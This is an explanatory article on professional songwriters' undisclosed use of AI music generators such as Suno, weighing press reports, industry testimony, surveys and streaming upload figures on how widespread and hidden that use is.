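# Hidden use of AI music generators by professional songwriters, and the debate over disclosure

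## How is a hit song made, and where do AI music generators come in?

An AI music generator is an online service that turns a text prompt, lyrics or an uploaded recording into finished audio, with vocals and instruments. Suno and Udio are the best known. Amateurs use them for fun, but professional songwriters and producers use them too. In March 2026, Rolling Stone reported that established ones keep quiet about it because they fear a backlash. The debate over disclosure is about whether someone who used a generator should have to tell co-writers, labels, streaming services or the public, and whether anyone could check. The answers depend largely on what the generator did, because many people work on a commercial song before its release and AI can take over the work of almost any of them.

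### From writing room to release

Most commercial songs start in a writing session, where two or more people work out the melody, harmony and lyrics. They also agree on splits, which are each writer's share of the song's ownership and income. Nashville, the centre of American country music, hosts hundreds of sessions a day, according to Charlie Harding's *The future of country music is here, and it's AI* (The Verge, late 2025).

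Many country stars record songs that other people wrote, so songwriters have to sell their songs. They need a demo, a draft recording that lets an artist, publisher or label hear the song. Traditionally they paid $500 to $1,000 to a "track guy", a producer who puts together the whole backing, or they booked a studio and hired session musicians.

The writers then pitch the demo to a publisher, which places songs and collects the income from them. The publisher plays it to labels and managers, and some of them pass it to the artist. If the artist likes the song, they "cut" it, meaning that a producer hires musicians and makes a new recording. A mixing engineer balances the separate parts, a mastering engineer prepares the final file, and the label releases the track. This process is slow. Jon Sherwood, who co-wrote the Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs hit "Backup Plan", told Harding that two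 years was the fastest he had seen a song get from the writing session to country radio.

The writers carry most of the risk, since a song that no artist records earns almost nothing. Demo players collect their fee whether or not the song comes out, and normally get no share of it if it does. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves' album *Golden Hour*, remembers musicians "making six figures only playing demo scale", the standard rate for that work.

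In pop and hip-hop, the producer often builds the track while the writers write, the artist may be in the room, and parts of the draft can be kept in the release. A generated guitar part from a pop session could therefore end up on the record, whereas a band will probably replace one in a Nashville demo when it re-records the song.

### Two works in one track

A released track contains two works, and most arguments about credit and payment depend on the difference between them. The composition is the song's melody, harmony and lyrics, and the sound recording is one recorded performance of it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020) explains that the two fall under different rules and commonly have different owners. The Office uses "Rolling in the Deep" as an example elsewhere. Adele and Paul Epworth wrote the song, and Aretha Franklin's version is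 a separate sound recording of their composition.

A composition's authors are its songwriters, while a recording's author can be the performer, the record producer or both, or another party if the recording counts as a work made for hire. When an American AM or FM station plays a song, it pays for the composition through a performing rights organisation such as ASCAP or BMI. It doesn't pay for the recording, because US law limits the performance right in recordings to digital audio transmissions. Songwriters can therefore live off radio play, but singers can't unless they also write.

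A listener can hear when a recording is much better than the song itself. RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026) describes a Nashville pitch meeting from a songwriter's seat. After a dozen or so songs, a track came on with an excellent guitar riff, playing that sounded like top session musicians, and a powerful, soulful vocal. The melody and lyrics were far weaker. The songwriter called it "a great recording of a bad song", and a man in the row behind muttered that he had recognised Suno in about ten seconds. Nobody could have told from the audio whether a person or the software wrote the words.

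### What a generator takes in and gives back

Suno needs only a short request, and one of its own sample prompts is for a rap song about walking the dog. A professional is more likely to start with finished lyrics, a hummed tune, a tapped beat, or a voice memo, the rough phone recording on which many songs first exist. For every request, Suno returns two complete recordings with singing, usually within seconds. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), the company uses signals about which version people prefer to learn what they are likely to enjoy.

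During 2026 Suno increasingly catered to people who already make music. Version 5.5 came out on March 26. It added Voices, which lets subscribers generate songs in their own singing voice (Shulman, 2026, *Suno v5.5*). To check that the voice is the user's own, Suno compares the singing with a random phrase that the user has to speak. Suno's *What's New in v5.5* recommends the feature to singers who want to demo a song without a microphone or a studio. The release also let subscribers upload their own catalogue and tune up to three personal versions of the model, so that the output sounds more like them.

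In August Suno launched Studio 2.0, an update to its production software that works with MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play instead of the sound itself. On September 9 it released v6 and began retiring its older models. According to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), a user can now change one section of a song by describing the change in plain language, such as having a gospel choir sing the chorus, and keep everything else. Users can also change a single word of the lyric, or pull a riff out of a track and build a beat around it. One of the three v6 models, v6-wild, is deliberately less predictable. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Engadget that musicians often want "a brainstorming partner" more than the single best result (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*).

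*The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people have used Suno, which has 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June. Users generate about 7 million tracks a day, or 98 million in two weeks. This is consistent with the composer Jennifer Walshe's claim, in *AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'* (2026), that Suno produces the equivalent of Spotify's whole catalogue every two weeks. These totals include both hobbyists and professionals, so they don't show how many working songwriters use Suno.

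Udio is well known but matters less here, because writers can't easily pitch a song they can't download. After its October 2025 partnership with Universal Music Group, the largest record company, Udio disabled downloads of audio, video and stems (the separate parts of a track), according to its *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership*. Suno kept downloads but capped them from September 3, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar* gives the limits as 20 songs a month on the Pro plan ($8 to $10 a month) and 60 on the Premier plan ($24 to $30 a month). Suno Studio, which only Premier subscribers get, has no download limit.

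The law is unsettled on what Suno may use as training data. Brody says the company trained v6 from scratch, partly on data licensed from partners including Warner Music Group and BMG, and without data from Universal or Sony. Those two are still suing over the earlier models, and Suno has admitted in court that it trained those models on audio taken from YouTube. GEMA, the German collecting society, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on July 31. Anyone who used Suno before September 2026 used one of the earlier models.

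### One session in Nashville

Harding's article opens with the clearest account of a generator at work in a professional writing room. Patrick Irwin, a songwriter who had moved to Nashville the year before, was writing with Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater. They had a voice memo of a song, "Hold On To You", with just guitar and vocals. Normally they would have called a track guy or booked a studio. Instead, one of them uploaded the memo to Suno and typed the prompt "traditional country, male vocal, folk country, story telling, 90s country, rhythmic". About thirty seconds later they had two produced demos with drums, bass, electric guitars and backing harmonies. Irwin told Harding that he was equally astonished and disturbed.

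The three writers had the words, the tune and the chords before anyone opened Suno, so the composition was essentially theirs. Suno supplied the arrangement, the playing, the singing and the mix, which make up nearly all of the sound recording. A track guy lost a fee of $500 or more, and a few players may have lost fees too. If a star records the song, a studio band will play it again, and the release need not contain any generated sound. In Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*, the country singer Joe Nichols says "Say La V" came about in roughly this way.

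The savings are enormous. Maggie Reaves, a songwriter with publishing deals at Dream 3 and Kobalt, writes about 200 songs a year and used to save up to demo them at $500 each. Demos of all 200 would have cost $100,000. She now pays Suno $96 a year. When she had one day to write for a major artist, she put the new song through Suno, and her publisher sent the result straight on. (The download cap would pinch her a little: 200 songs a year is about 17 a month, which leaves almost no room on a Pro plan for second attempts.)

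Harding compared the sound to a dated, over-compressed MP3 and found the vocals grainy and too perfectly in tune. Reaves thought 70 percent of the output was good enough to play in the car, and a demo doesn't need to be better than that. Both judgements predate v5.5 and v6, so the gap between a generated demo and a releasable recording has probably narrowed.

His article has limits as evidence. He spoke to named musicians and a dozen anonymous insiders, but the labels, the major publishers and Suno gave no comment. He also covered only one city and one genre, where writing and performing are unusually separate jobs. Still, his account of how the tools fit into the work is detailed, and several of his named sources use them.

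### Where AI can enter

The Nashville demo is one entry point among several:

1. Lyrics. Suno has a lyrics generator, and a writer can also get words from a chatbot, as Harding did with Claude for a test song of his own. Nashville writers mostly keep this job for themselves. Harding calls Suno's lyrics "cloyingly cliche", though many of his sources said the same of country radio.
2. Melody. Jacob Durrett, a producer at the Nashville company Big Loud, gives Suno a half-finished guitar idea and gets back several melodies and whole songs. He describes the gain as more one of productivity than of creativity.
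3. Demo. This is the main use in Harding's reporting. Publishers also run old catalogue songs through Suno to find a new angle on them.
4. Sample, a piece of an existing recording that a producer reuses in a new one, normally under licence. The publisher Eric Olson likes generated samples because they need no clearance and nobody else will have used the same one.
5. A replaced word. Suno's example for v6 is changing "love" to "light". In a conventional recording the singer would have to come back and sing the line again.
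6. Backing parts, such as drums, bass, guitar or harmony vocals. The generated audio can go into the release, or a musician can copy it. Lefsetz (2026), in *Suno Demos*, passes on a story from the guitarist Kenny Greenberg, who was in the studio when the country star Kenny Chesney asked for one instrument on a demo to be replicated exactly. The demo was Suno's.
7. Lead vocal. The voice may be an invented singer's, the user's own, or an imitation of somebody else's. Several sources told Harding that writers now pitch to stars like Dustin Lynch and Jelly Roll with demos in artificial copies of the stars' own voices. Lynch's manager confirmed it.
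8. Mixing and mastering. Here AI tools balance and polish sound that already exists. Durrett would like them to take over the dull preparation too, like renaming files.

Lyrics and melody belong to the composition, while samples, lead vocals and mixing belong to the recording. Replacing a word in the lyrics changes both. Backing parts are harder to classify, because a good enough riff can become part of the composition. Reaves asked Harding what the protocol is when an artist uses a lead line that Suno generated, and Harding had no answer.

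Most of the uses on the list are generative, meaning the software invents words, notes or a performance. Mixing and mastering are usually technical, and so is stem separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass without composing anything. Many musicians who dislike the generative uses don't mind the technical ones. In Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios*, the producer A.B. Eastwood told the Nashville Banner that he accepts AI as a post-production tool, but he was shocked when a co-producer, halfway through writing a song, proposed running it through Suno to hear it as '90s R&B.

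The software blurs that line because a single request can involve both stem separation and generating new music. One of the sample requests for v6 reads "Sample the riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar, build a beat around it". Isolating the guitar is stem separation, and the beat is new music.

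## What did Rolling Stone report, and how strong is its evidence?

Rolling Stone's article of late March 2026 was mostly about generative uses: demos that software plays and sings, invented soul samples, and possibly records in the charts. The magazine quoted songwriters and producers with major credits, and reported that the tools are common at the top of the business but that hardly anyone there admits to using them. The Decoder summarised the article and quoted its sources in *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*. The sources give good evidence that established songwriters use generators but weaker evidence that they hide it, and none of the people quoted could count those who do.

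These are the main claims as The Decoder summarised them:

| Speaker | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears | A "big star" texted her for songs. She put her lyrics and chords into an AI tool and sent back a polished demo almost at once. The star wanted to record it. | First-hand |
| Christy | A singer who heard an AI demo complained that "this robot" was singing it better. | First-hand, if Christy was in the room |
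| Michelle Lewis, who has written for Cher and Hilary Duff | Writers in Nashville and Los Angeles turn lyrics and chords into fully arranged demos, and praise the tools in private. | Second-hand |
| David Baron, a producer | AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts. | Belief |
| Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer | "More than half" of sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-made samples. | Guess |
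| No named speaker | Major labels have no software that reliably detects AI music, so they rely on an honour system, meaning that they trust people to report their AI use truthfully. | Unattributed |

### What Christy did and what Lewis heard

Christy's demo is the best evidence, because she describes her own work under her own name. The star had asked her directly, so the generated demo didn't go through a publisher or label before reaching the singer. But the star is anonymous, and may never release the song despite wanting to record it. If a record does come out, a producer may well have remade every sound on it.

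It's also unclear who wrote the melody. The Decoder mentions only lyrics and chords as Christy's input, and Lewis describes other writers working the same way. Patrick Irwin and his co-writers in Nashville, by contrast, uploaded a recording with singing on it, so their melody already existed. If Christy entered only lyrics and chords, the software generated the melody and so supplied part of the composition, which matters more than producing a cheap demo. But Christy may also have sung the tune into the tool.

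Neither of her stories involves much secrecy. She told them to a national magazine, and the singer who complained about the robot obviously knew what it was. Any reporter who writes about hidden behaviour has this problem, because people who describe their own use under their own names aren't hiding it. Rolling Stone had to rely on people like Lewis, who pass on what others tell them, for evidence that songwriters keep their use quiet.

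Lewis is well placed to hear such things because she co-founded Songwriters of North America, an advocacy group. She told the magazine that songwriters privately call the tools "kind of awesome", because a writer who works alone with a generator doesn't have to share the copyright or pay a producer. Her account fits the prices that Charlie Harding's sources in Nashville gave him. Several of those sources also described their own use on the record, so the claim about demos doesn't depend on Rolling Stone alone.

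Lewis has no obvious motive to exaggerate the software's merits either. She also works in children's animation, which she describes as "low-hanging fruit" for AI, and she says that "no one's working". Her account doesn't make clear how many songwriters have confided in her, how many of them have had hits, or whether they hide their use of AI from co-writers and labels or only from fans.

### Baron's belief and Young Guru's guess

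Baron could be right without revealing anything new, because songs by acts known to be AI-made had already topped Billboard charts in 2025. *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, from New York University's entertainment law journal, describes the R&B act Xania Monet, for which Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and Suno generates the vocals and instruments. Monet's song "How Was I Supposed to Know" topped two R&B digital sales charts in the same week. "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped the country digital sales chart, according to WNYC's *How AI Songs Got on Your Spotify Playlist*.

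So Baron's belief is news only if he means that a human star has released a record containing AI-generated music and hasn't disclosed it. The Decoder doesn't quote him naming a song, so nobody can check whether he is right.

Young Guru's figure sounded firmer when repeated. The Verge's *AI music suno udio art lawsuit* (2026), a running news page, quotes Rolling Stone's sentence, in which he "guesses" that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop is now made with AI funk and soul samples. The Decoder presented the guess as an estimate, then wrote in a subheading that more than half of the tracks "are reportedly AI-generated". That is a different claim, because a producer can build a beat around one generated sample, program the drums by hand and give it to a rapper who writes every word.

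He is in a good position to notice a trend, and the motive he describes is real, since a generated sample lets a producer avoid paying for a licence and hiring musicians. But it isn't clear whether he means half of all beats made or half of released songs. Producers make far more beats than anyone releases, and AI samples could be much more common among all the beats they make than in released songs.

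Licensing a sample from an old record leaves paperwork that generating one doesn't, so requests for permission could provide a rough test. If AI samples had displaced that many old records, those requests would probably have dropped sharply. The Decoder reports no figures on them.

At least Young Guru isn't selling anything here. When the producer Timbaland launched an AI music project in 2025, Young Guru publicly urged him not to do it (Michigan Public, *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine*, 2025). "Human expression can never be reduced to this!!!" he wrote on Instagram. Still, his alarm about AI music could lead him to overestimate it.

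### What nobody produced

The point about labels is somewhat too broad, because detection software already existed. The Verge had reported that the streaming service Deezer was offering other companies a detector, which Deezer says is 99.8 percent accurate on AI songs. The harder cases are a single generated bass line in an otherwise human recording and a generated demo that a band has re-recorded. In the second case, the released song contains no generated audio to detect.

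If labels do take everyone's word about whether they used AI, they had no count to give Rolling Stone. The Decoder mentions no count. It adds figures from a survey by the audio company Sonarworks, in which a minority of respondents regularly used AI tools, but people who hide their AI use from the public may also hide it in a survey.

The Decoder's account also does not include a named hit in which someone concealed generated material, or a document such as a session file, a contract or the history of a Suno account. The only performer it names as a user is the singer Teddy Swims, who had admitted it himself and drew heavy criticism.

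Some of this evidence would be missing if people were hiding their use, since a songwriter who fears a backlash won't give a reporter the project file. But it would also be missing if only a few people were doing it, so its absence can't support the report. The named sources do establish that at least one writer with major credits has pitched an AI-generated demo to a star, and that a well-connected colleague hears of many others doing similar work.

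### The Ozempic remark

The best-known line about hidden AI use came from Mikey Shulman, chief executive of Suno, which sells an AI music generator. In January 2026 he told The Guardian that Suno was the Ozempic of the music industry, because "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". Ozempic is a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, often without telling anyone.

According to Simpson in *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, Shulman had been arguing that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, and that they admit this more readily one-on-one. He then introduced the Ozempic comparison with "It was described to me", so he was repeating what an unnamed person had told him, in the middle of an argument for his product.

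Later coverage repeated the comparison without that context. The Decoder's headline attributes it to "insiders". In October the Irish Times put it above Walshe's column, followed by "Everyone is on it". The summary underneath said that it's impossible to know who is using Suno, which would make the claim about everyone impossible to verify.

Shulman clearly benefits if people believe the claim, because it reassures users who feel embarrassed and makes non-users wonder whether they are falling behind.

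A rumour that professionals use Suno can bring in new users whether or not it's accurate. In *Why Suno's AI is so useful and inspiring for human songwriters*, Welton (2025) writes that he had spent years trying to make demos good enough to pitch. Then he heard the producer and YouTuber Rick Beato mention in a video that even Nashville songwriters had begun to make their demos with Suno. "If those cats are accepting the tool, I sure as heck am," he wrote.

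By April, Shulman was telling The Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't meet many producers or songwriters who aren't using Suno "at least a little bit", and that people were becoming more comfortable saying so, according to Black Enterprise. He may well be describing his meetings accurately, but producers who detest Suno have little reason to meet its chief executive, and "a little bit" could mean one experiment.

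Attitudes toward AI music hadn't changed everywhere, either. *AI Music's Tipping Point Has Arrived in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026) describes two protests from the same few weeks. A record store in Portland cancelled an AI musician's listening party after complaints, and students at Berklee College of Music protested against a course in AI songwriting.

### Private talk and hostile witnesses

In a later video, Beato said that professional songwriters had told him privately that they use AI, according to Neon Music. Like Lewis, he is a well-connected person relaying what colleagues said in confidence. His account supports hers because they have different jobs and audiences. But music is a small profession, and Nashville is a small part of it, so Lewis, Beato and the person who gave Shulman the Ozempic line could have heard from overlapping groups of friends. In that case, their three reports would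 not be fully independent.

MusicRadar's *Everyone is using these tools* reports similar testimony from a different scene, electronic music, where artists at all levels are said to use AI and prefer not to discuss it.

Testimony from opponents of AI is more useful, because they gain nothing by making it look respectable. Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not "Just Like AutoTune"* condemns generators as a replacement for human performance and objects to how Suno trained its models. Yet it concedes that many musicians use AI and that Suno demos have become commonplace in country songwriting. It also says that people use AI "unabashedly", which is hard to reconcile with the picture of an industry that keeps its use secret.

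The songwriter who wrote about the Nashville pitch meeting for RealClearBooks was also open about using AI. He uploaded one of his own songs to Suno and conceded that the AI singer had possibly sung it better than he ever could. He kept the generated instruments, replaced the voice with his own, and published an explanation of how he did it. His experience supports Christy's anecdote about the singer and the robot. But he places himself in the "minor leagues" and has no famous name to protect, so cases like his can't show how hitmakers behave, even though they show that the tools work for songwriters.

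### Mason against Herstand

Harvey Mason Jr. and Ari Herstand both work in studios but give opposite answers on how common AI is there. Mason, a producer who has worked with Janet Jackson and Beyoncé, runs the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. On January 29, 2026, he said he couldn't remember a recent song or room without "some form of AI", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Harvey Mason jr. on AI, Grammy eligibility*. He also suspected some Grammy entrants weren't being fully open about it. At a later Academy panel, he said of the producers and songwriters he works with that "every single one of them is using AI".

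Herstand, a Los Angeles musician who runs Ari's Take, an advice business for independent artists, called this "patently false" in *AI Music Is An Abomination*. He wrote that the studio he had been in the week before didn't use AI, and neither did many songwriters, producers and artists he had recently spoken to, including several Grammy winners.

Herstand's examples would refute a claim that everyone in music uses AI, but not a claim about the rooms Mason has been in. When The Verge pressed Mason on the January quote in *AI is blowing up music. How should the Grammys handle it?*, he limited it to pop and R&B and said others' experience might differ. In the same interview, months after Harding's article about Nashville, he was surprised to hear how far AI had spread in country music, which shows that even as head of the Recording Academy he doesn't have a good view of the genres he doesn't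 work in.

Herstand also asks why, if use is so widespread, no songwriter or producer talks about it proudly unless Suno is paying them. That silence is weak evidence against widespread use, because the disputed claim is that people use AI and hide it. He more or less concedes this when he says that, if the claim is true, they are keeping quiet because they're ashamed.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as "using" AI. Mason's list runs from people who generate whole tracks to people who use AI as a rhyming dictionary. In between are people who use it for chord progressions, drum loops, backing vocals, or a second verse that copies the rhyme scheme of the first. Stereogum quotes a similar list, which runs from somebody who texts a description of their mood and gets back a complete song to somebody who uses AI when they can't finish a bridge.

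Herstand objects to tracks generated entirely by AI. He accepts that songwriters now use Claude or ChatGPT as they once used a thesaurus, and he says that most of the plugins in everyone's recording software are built on AI. By that standard he agrees with Mason. He also explains that a producer would prompt Suno for a bass line instead of waiting until Thursday for a bassist because labels want more hits, faster and for less money.

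Mason and Herstand also hear from different people. Mason sits in on commercial pop and R&B sessions, where deadlines are short and the producer usually builds the track at a computer. If writers use these tools in front of Mason, who runs the Grammys, they can't be hiding them from everyone in the industry, so they must be hiding them mainly from the public. Herstand's readers are independent musicians, who compete with generated tracks for the same pool of streaming royalties. He has publicly called AI music an abomination, so a friend who uses Suno at home has good reason not to tell him.

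Their roles also give them different incentives. Mason runs awards that accept songs made with AI but won't honour an AI performer for singing, a policy that is easier to defend if nearly every entrant has used the technology somewhere. He also represents musicians who fear AI, and he told The Verge that he finds parts of it disturbing. Herstand wants streaming services to stop paying royalties on wholly generated music, and he worries that they'll see no reason to act if the head of the Academy says everybody uses AI.

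Mason and Herstand could both be right about the same song. If a songwriter asked a chatbot for rhymes and then recorded the song with a live band, Mason would count it as made with AI, but Herstand would see no AI in use if he visited the recording session.

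## How many music professionals use AI, and can surveys count what people hide?

Mason and Herstand each generalised from the studios they had been in. Surveys can reach far more people. In those that companies and collecting societies ran in 2025 and 2026, the share of musicians who said they use AI ranged from 32 to 87 percent, mostly because the surveys covered different groups and defined AI differently. Far fewer respondents said they generate music with it, and none of the surveys can show how many hit songwriters do so and hide it. A technique called a list experiment could give a better estimate.

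### The Sonarworks survey

The survey figures that The Decoder cited alongside Rolling Stone's report came from Sonarworks, which makes software that corrects the sound of speakers and headphones. Sonarworks also sells VoiceAI, a virtual vocalist, so it has a stake in how musicians feel about AI. It commissioned the survey from the recording magazine Sound On Sound, and Inglis presented the results in the February 2026 article *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

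The magazine recruited people through an open invitation, *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* (2025), to "producers, engineers, sound designers and creators worldwide". The survey took five to eight minutes, and everyone who finished it entered a prize draw for a pair of calibrated headphones, a licence for Sonarworks' correction software, or VoiceAI.

The survey had 1,194 respondents. More than 70 percent were working professionals with over a decade's experience in production and engineering, which Inglis takes as a reason to be confident that the results are representative. Their experience makes their answers worth hearing, but it isn't a very good reason to think the sample is representative, because the respondents were readers of a recording magazine who chose to answer questions about AI. The sample also included few songwriters. In the breakdown that Sonarworks published, 43.1 percent were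 producers, 21.3 percent were audio engineers and 13.7 percent, or about 164 people, were songwriters.

In *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech*, Owsinski reports that about 21 percent of respondents called themselves regular users of AI and almost 49 percent said they were still experimenting. Together they make up the seven in ten who use AI at least occasionally. About 15 percent weren't interested. The experimenters could include people who tried a tool once and gave up, and more than a quarter of all respondents said the tools they had tried weren't good enough for professional work.

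The list of tasks is more informative than the total:

| What respondents used AI for | Share |
|---|---|
| Audio restoration, such as removing noise | 58% |
| Mixing | 38% |
| Mastering | 34% |
| Lyrics and ideas | 30% |
| Vocal processing | 26% |
| Composing or generating music | 21% |
| Sound design | 19% |

(Owsinski gives 48 percent for mixing, but Sonarworks' own chart has 38.)

Restoration, mixing and mastering are technical uses. Only two rows are clearly about inventing words or music. Some people will have ticked both, so the two can't simply be added, but between 30 and 51 percent of respondents used AI for at least one of them. For music alone the share was 21 percent, or about 250 people. That category probably includes tools that suggest chords as well as services like Suno, so the share who told Sonarworks they use an AI music generator is likely to be lower still. (It's a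 coincidence that 21 percent were also regular users. Somebody who removes hiss with AI every day is a regular user and may never have generated a note.)

On these figures, about seven in ten respondents use AI in Mason's broad sense, but at most one in five use it in the way Herstand objects to. The larger figure mostly reflects noise removal, so it is poor evidence about the use of Suno.

### Why the totals run from 32 to 87 percent

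LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports the highest total. LANDR sells AI mastering and surveyed its own community. Tracklib's *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) reports the lowest. Tracklib sells licensed samples of existing records, a business that AI-generated samples threaten, and recruited respondents from its social media followers. Moises and Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) falls in between. Moises makes an app best known for stem separation, and Water & Music publishes research on the music business.

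| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Use AI | Generate music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | 1,241 people from its own community, autumn 2025 | AI "somewhere in their workflow", including promotion | 87% | 29% use song generators at some stage |
| Sonarworks | 1,194 people who took up Sound On Sound's invitation, autumn 2025 | Regular, occasional or experimental use | 70% | 21% use composition tools |
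| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them from Moises' users and followers, late 2025 | "Music-related work in the last 12 months" | 67% | 16% generated a full song from a text prompt |
| Tracklib | 1,734 of its followers, 6% of them professionals, October 2025 | "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" | 32% | 2% generate full songs |

Moises and Tracklib asked about tasks only if respondents had already said they use AI, so their figures of 24 and 6 percent are shares of AI users. The last two rows of the table convert these figures to shares of all respondents.

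Much of the gap between the totals comes from how the surveys worded their questions. A guitarist who isolated one vocal last spring would say yes to Moises and probably no to Tracklib, which asked about current use. A singer who made her cover art with AI would count as a user for LANDR, which asked about 52 ways AI can help with creating or promoting music, but not for Tracklib, which asked only about production. LANDR's question about song generators is also broader than those in the other two surveys because it includes people who generate just a vocal or an instrumental part.

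The samples differ at least as much. Most of Tracklib's respondents were beginners or hobbyists, and its customers like old records enough to pay to sample them. Moises found that 78 percent of professionals had used AI, compared with 60 percent of hobbyists, so a sample full of hobbyists would tend to produce a lower total even with identical wording. Companies that recruit among people who already use their AI products will find a lot of AI users. Each sponsor got a result that suits its business, but surveying its own customers was enough to produce that result without cheating.

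Headlines exaggerated the results further. LANDR's respondents ranged from beginners to experts, but *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, an article Ari's Take wrote with LANDR, described them as "producers". (Ari's Take is Herstand's business, so he published one of the highest estimates even though he called Mason's claim patently false.) Tracklib exaggerated in the other direction by announcing its survey as *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), although 45 percent of its respondents were neutral. Of the respondents who used AI, 31 percent generated parts of songs, which is about a tenth of all respondents. That is far below Young Guru's guess of more than half for sample-based hip-hop, but his guess was for the share of tracks rather than people, and most of Tracklib's respondents were amateurs.

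Collecting societies, which gather royalties on behalf of songwriters, are better placed to run such a survey because they have a list of their members. Teosto's *AI in the Music Industry 2025* (2025) explains that the Finnish society emailed its questionnaire to all its members and circulated the link through partner organisations and social media. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 1,108 people responded. *Vastuullinen tekoäly* (2025), a summary of Teosto's position on responsible AI, says that 47 percent of music creators use AI in their work. This is probably the least skewed of the totals, since Teosto didn't recruit among the users of an AI product. However, it's also the oldest, and it still depends on who chose to respond.

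*Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,630 members of the British society PRS for Music. Its sample of songwriters is far larger than Sonarworks' 164. But the published results cover worries and policy, with 79 percent fearing competition from AI-generated music and 92 percent wanting AI tools to be transparent about how they generate it. PRS's strategy chief, John Mottram, says in the same article that music creators "are already using AI", but he doesn't give a number.

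### Who answers, and what they will admit

Even if every respondent told the truth, we could learn little about hit songwriters from the surveys, because they group people by job, skill or income rather than by whether they have written hits. Moises defines a professional as anyone who earns some money from music and doesn't call themselves a hobbyist, which includes wedding singers as well as people who write for Beyoncé. If ten of Sonarworks' 164 songwriters had written hits, one person's answer would change the result for that group by ten percentage points. Busy, successful writers also have less reason than most to spend eight minutes on a survey for a chance to win headphones.

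People also disagree about what AI is. About four-fifths of the Moises sample came from the company's own users and followers, yet a third of all respondents said they hadn't used AI for music in the past year, or weren't sure. At least 13 percent of the whole sample must therefore have been Moises users or followers who gave one of those answers, even if everyone recruited elsewhere did too. Some of them may follow the company without using the app. Others probably use it to mute the bass line and play along, and don't consider that AI. The opposite mistake is also possible. In Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026), a survey of people who use the company's guitar, notation and audio software, nearly 70 percent had used "AI features" in the previous three months, mostly noise removal. A songwriter who generates finished demos and a podcaster who removes a hum would both be counted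 as users of AI features.

Other people know they use a generator but don't want to say so. When Sonarworks asked directly about openness, only 6 percent said they would prefer to deliberately conceal their use of AI. A large majority chose either full transparency or "situational disclosure", which means acknowledging AI use if somebody asks. A songwriter who sends a publisher a Suno demo without mentioning the AI can honestly choose situational disclosure, provided nobody ever asks. Much of the silence Rolling Stone described would fit that category, so the survey doesn't necessarily contradict its account.

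An older survey by Pirate, a chain of rehearsal and recording studios, shows how much the answers depend on how the question is worded. Of the 1,141 musicians Pirate surveyed in Britain, the United States and Germany, 53 percent said worry about their audience's reaction would stop them from declaring the tools they had used, according to Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results*. Only 25 percent had tried AI, so many were imagining what they would do. Pirate's question included a sympathetic reason for keeping quiet, whereas Sonarworks' respondents had to choose an option that sounds like a confession. Attitudes may also have changed between the surveys, but a fall from 53 percent to 6 percent is too large for that to be the most likely explanation.

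Sonarworks' research has given conflicting impressions of whether producers hide their use of AI. In April 2025, its chief executive discussed an earlier study in an interview with Entrepreneur. The magazine's headline began *‘You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It’* and included the claim that tons of producers are "secretly using AI". Less than a year later, hardly anyone in the company's new survey wanted to hide their use of it.

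People still want to look good when they fill in an anonymous form, and the Sonarworks survey may not have felt anonymous, since Sound On Sound promised to email the winners of the prize draw. Among Tracklib's followers, 82 percent were against generating full songs from text prompts, and 83 percent thought producers should be forced to disclose AI when they distribute music. Anyone among them who secretly generates songs would have to admit to something most of their peers condemn. Tracklib's 2 percent is therefore best read as the share willing to admit to generating songs.

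### What the upload figures count

Streaming services can count AI-generated tracks without surveying musicians. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Such tracks reportedly make up about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music, according to Barmack (2026) in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*.

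AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer and less than 0.5 percent of listening on Apple Music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track in their playlists. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it believes that fraud is the main reason people upload them. Typically, the uploader uses bots to play the tracks and then collects the royalties.

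So the upload figures mostly describe spammers and hobbyists. They also count tracks rather than people, and one person can upload thousands. If 99 songwriters each released ten songs made without AI and one spammer uploaded 1,000 generated tracks, just over half of the uploads would be AI-generated, but all of those would come from 1 percent of the people.

The figures also leave out demos, which are what professionals are most likely to make with AI. Demos never reach Deezer, and its figure of 90,000 counts only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, so it also excludes releases with just one generated part. Even if all 90,000 had come from Suno, they would be only 1.3 percent of the roughly 7 million tracks that Suno's users make each day, and the rest would include any demos made by hit songwriters.

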